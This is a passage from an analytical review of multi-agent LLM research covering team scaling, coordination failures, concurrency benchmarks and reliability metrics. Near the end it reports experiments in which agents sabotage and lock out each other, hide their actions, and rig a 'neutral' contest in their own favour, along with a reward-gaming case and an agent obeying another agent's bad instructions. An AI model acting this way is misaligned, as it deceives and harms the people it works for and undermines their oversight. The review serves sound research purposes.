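- One agent does the whole task, in at most 10 steps.
- Three independent agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their answers.
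- In the centralised design, a lead agent directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate as equals for three rounds.
- The hybrid design has a lead agent but also lets workers send each other some messages.

Finance-Agent consists of questions for a junior financial analyst, BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from many web pages, and WorkBench covers office tasks such as email and calendars. In PlanCraft, an agent must craft objects in Minecraft from a limited inventory. The table gives success rates averaged over the models. Some figures for independent agents are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentage changes.

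| Benchmark | One agent | Best team design | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes. Centralised teams scored 63.1% on financial questions, which is 80.9% higher than the single agents' 34.9%, and the losses on PlanCraft range from 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the work can be divided. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step uses, so the steps fail Bernstein's condition for independence and the agents mostly interfere with each other.

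According to the paper, every design had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, but its other figures are hard to reconcile with this. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal token use they should have had almost the same number of successes per 1,000 tokens. The paper reports 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. A single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while three workers, each taking three steps in each of five rounds, could take 45 in total.

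The gain on financial questions may therefore come partly from a larger budget, and the study can't show how much of it would remain if the budgets were equal. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, since the teams did worse even though they probably used a larger budget there too.

### The limit of three or four agents

A turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, independent agents 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, where *n* is the number of agents:

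turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

The curve gives about 24 turns for three agents, 36 for four and 157 for ten. If each team has a total of 4,800 tokens, three agents have about 200 tokens per turn, four have about 130 and ten have about 30, barely a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

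This limit depends on the size of the budget. Agents on real projects often use millions of tokens, and a budget a hundred times as large would give ten agents about 3,000 tokens per turn. The curve is also a weak basis for predictions about large teams, because it comes from designs with one to four agents. It mixes the effects of team size and design, since independent and decentralised teams had three agents each but took very different numbers of turns. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Three or four agents is a sensible limit for a very small budget, but larger budgets need their own tests.

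### Error amplification

The paper's most quoted number is 17.2, for the "error amplification" of independent agents. The first version of the paper defines this measure as a ratio:

error amplification = failure rate of the team ÷ failure rate of one agent

By this definition, one agent has a value of 1.0. The paper gives 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents.

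These values can't be ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. Independent agents failed 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2, and the ratios for the other three designs are all close to 1.0. The current version of the paper, which covers 260 configurations, resolves this by separating a task-level measure, which compares failures, from the trace-level measure that produced the 17.2. The trace-level measure comes from an analysis of the text in the agents' logs, and the paper applies one value per design to all benchmarks.

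Independent agents therefore don't fail 17 times as often as one agent, although readers could easily think so from the summary for Google, where Kim and Liu write only that such teams "amplified errors by 17.2x". The ranking of the designs is more believable than the numbers. A lead agent can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer, while independent agents have no such check. In the logs, the rate of failures to use already established facts was 8.3% with a lead agent and 24.1% among independent agents. More communication is not always safer, though. The rate of misunderstandings and clashes between agents was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

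The first version also reported that errors spread further when agents had more tools. That effect was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks.

### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters that predicts a design's success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Kim and Liu write that it identifies the best design for 87% of "unseen task configurations". That is much better than random choice, which would be right 20% of the time, or an equation based only on the model's ability, which was right 54% of the time. The researchers held these configurations back when fitting the equation, but they fitted it to other results from the same benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on a new kind of task.

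The equation did much worse with new models, even on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark it had been fitted to. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that hybrid teams would come first with 56.0%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model. The current version of the paper also acknowledges that success rates on an entirely new benchmark are hard to predict.

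A simpler rule has held up better, which is that extra agents seldom help when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), and it was right in 94% of cases. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano scored 5% alone and 35% with a lead agent and workers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% alone and at most 70% in any team.

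Each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be off by 20 points either way. The comparison also uses the best of four teams against a single agent, which gives the teams four chances to get a high score by luck. The losses above 45% are therefore better evidence than the gains below it. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical selection rule instead of a universal principle.

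If the rule is right, teams will raise scores on any given benchmark by less as models improve. But teams may still be useful, because people also give better models harder tasks. BrowseComp-Plus was hard for all three newer models, and two of them did much better in teams. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2, which already scored 45% alone, gained only three points.

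### Later tests with matched budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. Each team had the same total number of thinking tokens as the single agent. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% across four models and two benchmarks, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for either arrangement to reason usefully.

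The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one benchmark, it scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in a debate with the same nominal budget of 500 tokens. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting was unreliable. A single call tended to produce much less visible thinking than the budget allowed, while a team's several calls produced more, so the debate may have scored higher only because it involved more thinking.

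Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to outperform teams. If a lead agent answers a question from its workers' summaries, a single agent with the full text could write the same summaries and give the same answer, so with ideal reasoning it can always do at least as well. Processing a text can't add information about the answer, a principle known in information theory as the data processing inequality. The argument assumes that a model makes perfect use of everything in its context window. Real models miss things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those cases.

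The newest matched test is in *PACE*, from November 2026, but its main experiment used a small, old model, Llama 3.1 8B. On difficult multiple-choice questions, five debating agents were right 56.7% of the time. A vote over 16 separate answers was right about 58% of the time and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Debate also made the agents' answers more uniform. All five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers given separately.

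In a second experiment, communication had more potential to help because each agent received only part of the evidence. The evidence given to all of them pointed to the wrong candidate out of four, and their private evidence pointed to the right one. Debating agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents that didn't communicate, which used about the same number of tokens. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. All five agents shared all their private facts on only 6% of the questions. A single agent with the complete evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. When one agent can read all the evidence, splitting it up is a bad idea. Stronger models may share facts better, though Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse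 than one alone.

The newest models in Google's tests date from late 2025, and Tran and Kiela's are older. There is less evidence for stronger models. The closest thing to a matched test is Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, where a swarm and independent agents performed about equally well per token in the projects' core code. Cursor's browser and database projects show that teams of newer models can finish very large jobs, but Cursor didn't try a single agent with the same budget on either project.

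### When a vote beats one stronger agent

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, published a mathematical theory of this choice in January 2026. In its main version, agents answer a yes-or-no question and a majority vote decides. An agent's edge is the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. The theory has five main variables:

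- *B* is the total budget, which can go to one agent or be split among many.
- β describes how fast a single agent improves. With *x* times the budget, its edge is *x*^β times as large.
- γ(*m*) is the fraction of the edge that survives when an agent reports its answer in a message of *m* tokens.
- ρ is the correlation between agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and close to 1 if they nearly always err together.
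- *W* is the context window. A lead agent can read at most *W*/*m* messages, so a larger team needs intermediate leads, arranged in a tree.

The last three determine a number, *s*, which describes how fast the team's edge grows as agents are added. Splitting a budget among *N* agents divides each agent's edge by *N*^β, and voting multiplies the team's edge by about *N*^*s*. A team therefore beats one agent with the same total budget when *s* is greater than β. This holds while individual agents are only slightly better than chance and the gains from voting are still growing.

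Suppose an agent with one unit of budget is right 60% of the time. If three such agents err independently and report perfectly, their majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If β is 0.25, giving all three units to one agent raises its edge from 0.2 to 0.26, so it is right about 63% of the time. If β is 0.5, it is right about 67% of the time. The team is therefore more accurate than the single agent only at the lower β.

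The team's advantage at β = 0.25 is fragile. If ρ is 0.5, the three agents in effect act as one half of the time, and their accuracy falls to 62.4%. If their errors are independent but the lead misreads one vote in ten, γ is 0.8 and the accuracy falls to 61.9%. Either problem is enough to make the single agent better. (This example ignores the cost of sending the votes, which would count further against the team.)

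The "phase transition" in the title concerns trees with many levels. In a tree built from groups of three with independent errors, each level multiplies a small edge by 1.5γ. The edge grows from level to level if γ is above two-thirds, but below that, when more than one vote in six is misread, it shrinks until the final answer is no better than a guess. A slight change in message quality can therefore determine whether a large hierarchy works at all.

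The theory explains that copies of one model often make a poor committee because they tend to make the same mistakes. But Liu and colleagues tested its predictions only on simulated agents. The theory also describes agents that all answer the same question, whereas the teams in Google's study probably did better on financial questions by dividing the work. A developer could estimate β, γ and ρ for a voting system, but would need a different theory for a team that writes a program.

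### Why eight agents looked cheapest

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) seems to contradict the limit of three or four. It reports on teams of 1 to 32 agents that built eight kinds of web application, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other.

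The measure is the team's total token use divided by the number of agents. Suppose one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens and eight agents build the same one with 40,000. The average falls from 10,000 to 5,000 tokens per agent, but total use quadruples. Total token use kept rising with team size in all eight cases. The measure also ignores whether the application works, and adding agents that do almost nothing would improve it. Eight agents may be a convenient size for spreading out the work, but this result gives no reason to expect more success for the same money. The model was a preview version of Kimi K2, so the number may not carry over to newer models.

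In a second, more relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues compared their own team of a coordinator and specialised agents with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older team framework, completed 51%. But the team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, which may explain the difference. The team used nearly the same number of tokens as Claude Code, which served as the single agent. It completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, a small difference for five applications, and it took 34% longer. The token counts are also doubtful, because the paper lists a total of 1,174 tokens for an application with about a thousand lines of working code, which is barely one token per line.

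## Do better models coordinate without enforced rules?

A team of agents can have all the tokens it needs and still fail because the agents coordinate badly. People who want agents to work as equals expect better models and better training to fix this. People who favour concurrency control expect the failures to continue until software enforces rules, however good the models become. Surveys of failed runs can be interpreted as supporting either view.

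### Two surveys of failed teams

The best-known survey is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts read about 150 transcripts from five systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines each. Three experts then labelled 15 transcripts independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions when they disagreed. In the final rounds, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

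The full collection has 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's model o1 labelled them. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported. No agent in the collection ran on a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

In the October 2025 version, 44% of the failures come from the system's design, 32% are classed as inter-agent misalignment, and 24% involve poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that inter-agent misalignment made up 36.9% in an earlier version, which had just over 200 transcripts. The most common specific failures in the later version are repeating finished steps (15.7%), reasoning one way and acting another (13.2%), and not noticing that the task is over (12.4%).

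*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test that splits a set of data among 2 to 100 agents. Every agent must submit the answer for the whole set, such as its largest number or a fully sorted list. In 1,620 runs on 30 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

Splitting the data among agents caused much of the trouble. On the most demanding tasks, teams of ten GPT-OSS agents succeeded 9% of the time, while one agent with all the data succeeded 60% of the time. The agents mostly sent messages in sensible patterns. When they looked for the largest number, for example, nearly all of them reported to one collector. But on the hardest tasks, runs in which one agent became an informal leader never succeeded, while a third of the runs without a leader did. Liu and colleagues think the leader received more data than it could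 handle, which is the bottleneck that critics of lead agents describe.

### Were these concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many coordination failures are old database problems, and they use both surveys as evidence. They attribute MAST's inter-agent failures to stale reads and inconsistent state, using the older figure of 36.9%. Three of the five researchers also worked on Silo-Bench.

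MAST gives this reading little support. Of the seven systems, only HyperAgent is described as running agents in parallel, and it supplied just 30 of the 1,642 transcripts. MetaGPT's agents work like an assembly line, and ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, one phase after another. Agents that take turns can still make stale reads, because one may rely on its memory of a file that another has since changed, but none of the 14 failure definitions describes this. The most common type in the inter-agent group, with about two-fifths of its failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which doesn't require a second agent. Some stale reads may be among the 6.8% of failures in which an agent went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking, but the labels don't show how many.

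MAST may also have little bearing on newer kinds of team. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems in MAST all had a shared orchestrator and a shared workspace. Some of MAST's failure types, including repeated steps, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps a private context.

Silo-Bench fits the concurrency argument better because its agents act at the same time. Its most common failure, at 37.2%, is premature submission, in which an agent answers before hearing from enough of the others. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting 28 of 100 agents. The next most common, at 29.9%, is consensus failure, in which agents submit different answers. Yang and colleagues add the two shares and report that concurrency problems cause "67.1% of failures".

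The sum is wrong because both shares are percentages of all classified runs, including successful ones, and because it counts the 67 runs with both problems twice. The correct count is 135 of about 300 runs, or 45%. As a share of the 148 failed runs, it could be as high as 91%, so the mistake doesn't exaggerate how common these problems are, but it is much less clear that they are concurrency problems.

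Silo-Bench runs in rounds. Messages sent in one round arrive at the start of the next, so all agents see the same state of the conversation. The data they hold never changes, so no agent can have a stale copy. Agents that used shared files could overwrite each other's notes, but DeepSeek also failed about 60% of the time when agents could only send messages, which nobody can overwrite.

A barrier, a rule that makes every agent wait until the others reach the same point, would have stopped the agent that had heard from only 28 others. But that agent had up to 100 rounds and could have waited without a rule. A rule can prevent a mistake that a more careful agent would avoid, so a rule's usefulness doesn't show that the lack of one caused the mistake. In 28.6% of runs, agents had all the data and still calculated wrongly, which no rule about access would fix. These runs overlap with the other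 two groups.

Liu and colleagues themselves blame the agents' reasoning. Meiklejohn (2026) agrees in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, concluding that better message passing can't help agents that don't combine the information they have. This explanation seems right for most of the failures in both surveys. It doesn't refute the case for concurrency control, since agents in both surveys had little chance to change things that others were relying on.

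Better system design can still help without a better model. Cemri and colleagues found that giving the agent acting as chief executive the final say raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, and that adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. Neither change controls concurrent access.

### Two programmers and one merge

Coding agents that change the same program have a harder coordination problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests such agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that can coexist but usually touch the same code. Two agents each write one feature in an isolated copy of the code and can message each other at any time. The test software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

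| Model | One agent writes both | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The success rates of the models that were best at programming fell by about two-fifths when each had to work with a copy of itself. Adding more agents lowered success further. On a sample of 46 tasks, it fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

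The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but not failures. GPT-5 did equally well with messaging switched off. One pair, working on a function that groups items in a list, exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The function needed a new setting for whether capital letters matter, which should have been off by default. One agent said this, but the other later reported that it was on, and neither noticed the contradiction.

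Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. They conclude that agents lack social intelligence. That may be true, but the set-up also contributed. Neither agent could see the other's code, so neither could check the other's claim that work was done, while the single agent could see everything.

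Later results from the same project suggest that performance depends on how the agents are organised. In May, CooperBench (2026) reported that two agents with a shared git repository passed 51% of tasks, a single agent passed 56%, and two agents with a lead, a shared task list and shared notes passed 61%. The pair with the shared repository trailed the single agent by about 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5 in January. The report doesn't name the model, and the set-up had changed too, so a better model, the shared repository or both may have narrowed the gap. The team with a lead took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, against 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent.

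### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) tested agents on a classic concurrency puzzle from 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second one, and the table is deadlocked.

Five copies of a model played the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down or wait. The figures below come from the revised paper and cover 20 to 30 games in each condition, with no messages between agents.

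| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Random play deadlocked least often because its choices differ from one philosopher to the next, while copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for the same fork. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each served about 50% more meals per step than random play, even though Claude deadlocked often. A game counts as deadlocked as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down at the next step. When agents took turns, Claude and Grok mostly failed by waiting too long, so the games ran out of time.

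Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most. They added a paragraph telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, and deadlocks fell from 90% to zero. Telling agents to vary their timing also brought deadlocks to zero, and telling them to think about what the others would do reduced them to 5%. One round of messages before each move barely helped, with 87% deadlocked, but with three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 games.

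In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's table, GPT-5.2 deadlocked 25% of the time and Gemini 90% under the same protocol. This contradicts their conclusion that the protocol determines the outcome and the model's ability does not. They also tested the rules about forks on only one model, and they put those rules only in the instructions, so the software didn't stop an agent from taking the wrong fork. The experiment shows that a fairly weak model can follow a good rule when given one, but not whether a stronger model would work out such a rule by itself.

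Training might teach agents to do this, but the reward has to measure the right thing. In June, the same researchers reported in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) that Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without serving any meals, because the reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. A Qwen3-14B model trained on this reward served fewer meals than the untrained version, though they did only one training run.

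### Building a game with up to 80 agents

In August 2026, Anthropic followed one family of models across generations, which none of these studies did. In one experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic measured how many of their pull requests the agents merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

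Agents running on the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but seldom combined their changes. In runs with 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The agents abandoned many because they conflicted with each other. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely by working in separate files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared a lot of code and merged most of their work.

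This is clear progress, though the models made it in different ways. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in effect adopted the rule that each file has one writer, which Cognition and Cursor had to design into their systems. Sonnet 5 needed the rule less, even though Sonnet models are smaller than Opus and Mythos models. This supports Anthropic's view that coordination is partly separate from general ability.

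All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls, which shows that merging code smoothly isn't enough to make a good product. Anthropic also tried assigning roles in the instructions, and tried naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. This is only weak evidence against lead agents, because naming a leader in a prompt is a much weaker measure than Cursor's hierarchy, in which the software controls who receives which task.

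### Agents that choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

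A duplicate branch name is easy to fix, but the same tendency did more damage when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A person might also check the queue too often, but a group of people would probably not all choose to send so many requests.

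The philosophers deadlock for the same reason, and the remedy in both cases is to make the agents behave differently, either with a rule that assigns them different forks or with software that limits how often each one may ask. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on shared practices, but notes that this depends on the model's willingness to cooperate. It also expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Anthropic doesn't compare conformity across its model generations, so these examples don't show whether the problem is shrinking. A more capable model could make it worse if its copies find the same best answer more reliably.

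### Facts that stay hidden

Agents also have to combine what they each know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. All four agents had the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts showing that the other was better were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups using other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

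The small model Llama 3.1 8B had earlier failed a similar test in *PACE*. Much larger models had the same trouble before one of them mostly overcame it.

The opposite risk is trusting reports too readily. In another experiment, an agent chose among routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

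However, newer models are not always more sceptical. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a study in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into teams of agents. When they told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

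### Three agents with contradictory orders

The last experiment recreates a conflict that Anthropic had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model were each told to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None of the agents had any information about the other two. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

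With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes hid what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up, and in many cases apologised and asked for a person to decide.

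Agents that ended in a truce had sometimes behaved badly before it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later restored the others' access. On a live service, the damage from that first hour might matter more than the apology. In a few Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up. The agent with the Rust version, which was likely to win a speed test, had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour it. The contest ended the fight, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them.

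Software could have prevented the fighting by allowing only one agent at a time to change the server, but it couldn't have decided which language was right. Serializability wouldn't have helped either, because if the agents had run one after another, each would have replaced the previous agent's work and only the last agent's work would have remained. The conflict is between the people who gave the orders, so the agents need either the judgment to stop and ask or a harness that makes them do so.

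### Missing skill or missing rules?

Newer Claude models are better at merging code, pooling scattered facts, spotting lies and ending conflicts. The evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and some of the largest gains appear in only one model. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that coordination can't improve without enforced rules. Anthropic warns that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". That is consistent with the gains if they come from particular training rather than general ability.

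The case for enforced rules is strongest where a model's skill can do little to prevent errors, such as when data changes just after an agent last checks it. No study has measured how often successive generations of models make stale reads when they share live data, so the evidence on whether models are getting better at coordination doesn't cover the main problem that concurrency control addresses.

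A better experiment would vary the models and the rules together. It would use tasks in which agents change things that others rely on, and give an older and a newer model the same budget under five arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Each agent finishes before the next starts | How often agents fail when no actions overlap |
| Agents work at the same time without rules | How much harm the overlap does |
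| The instructions contain rules | Whether agents follow a good rule without enforcement |
| Software reports relevant changes but blocks nothing | Whether agents only lacked information |
| Software enforces the rules | Whether enforcement adds anything further |

If agents using the newer model did as well working at the same time without enforced rules as they did working in sequence, the older model lacked skill. If both models did worse by about the same amount when the work overlapped, and only enforcement recovered the loss, the problem was a lack of enforced rules. The fourth arrangement matters because software that rejects a write usually also tells the agent that something has changed. Without that comparison, researchers could credit enforcement for a benefit that came from the notification.

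Existing studies have not compared several models both with and without enforced rules. Hasan and BusiReddyGari varied the instructions for one model without enforcing any rules. The CoAgent study compared several kinds of enforcement, also with one model. Anthropic compared many models, but did not test them with and without enforced rules.

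## Can retries, checkpoints and undo make agents dependable?

Some failures have nothing to do with coordination. A server crashes halfway through a task, the network loses a reply, or an agent working alone makes a mistake. Engineers handle these failures by retrying, returning to a saved state or reversing the action. How well this works depends on the failure and on what people mean by dependable. An agent with a high average score can still fail regularly at a task that somebody needs done every day.

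### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report average success, but a company that uses agents for customer service also needs to know whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents help simulated customers, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits programming problems, where tests can identify a correct answer among the attempts.

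An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task eight times in a row, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at each task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%.

Real agents fall in between. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks in single runs and 25% when a task counted only if all eight runs succeeded. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on each task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have found some tasks much easier than others. A business that can identify the tasks an agent usually fails can avoid giving it those tasks.

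### How small errors add up

The same arithmetic applies within a run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to work out how long a task an agent can manage:

longest task = ln(required success rate) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

If an agent must succeed 50% of the time, 99% accuracy per step allows tasks of 69 steps, and 99.9% allows about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

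These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never corrects one. Both works treat this as a baseline, not a description of real agents.

Errors may cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%. It completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. Accuracy can also fall during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy averaged 58% in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. One likely reason is that the harness resends the whole history, including mistakes, at every step. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that researchers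 can't yet reliably predict which.

If a check immediately catches and repairs four out of five errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers. It also cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. The check therefore usually has to come from outside the agent, as with the compiler and tests in the Bun port or Cognition's separate reviewer.

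### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because averaging it in could hide rare but severe failures.

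Over 24 months, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much faster. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, but some still gave different results when a request was reworded. The newest models clearly improved in two areas. They broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, though, they were no better than earlier models at telling which of their answers were wrong.

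Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, they measure the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If one model succeeds at a hard task 10% of the time and its successor succeeds 70% of the time, consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.16, even though the chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to 17%. The overall score is also higher for agents that take the same actions and spend the same amount each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a customer.

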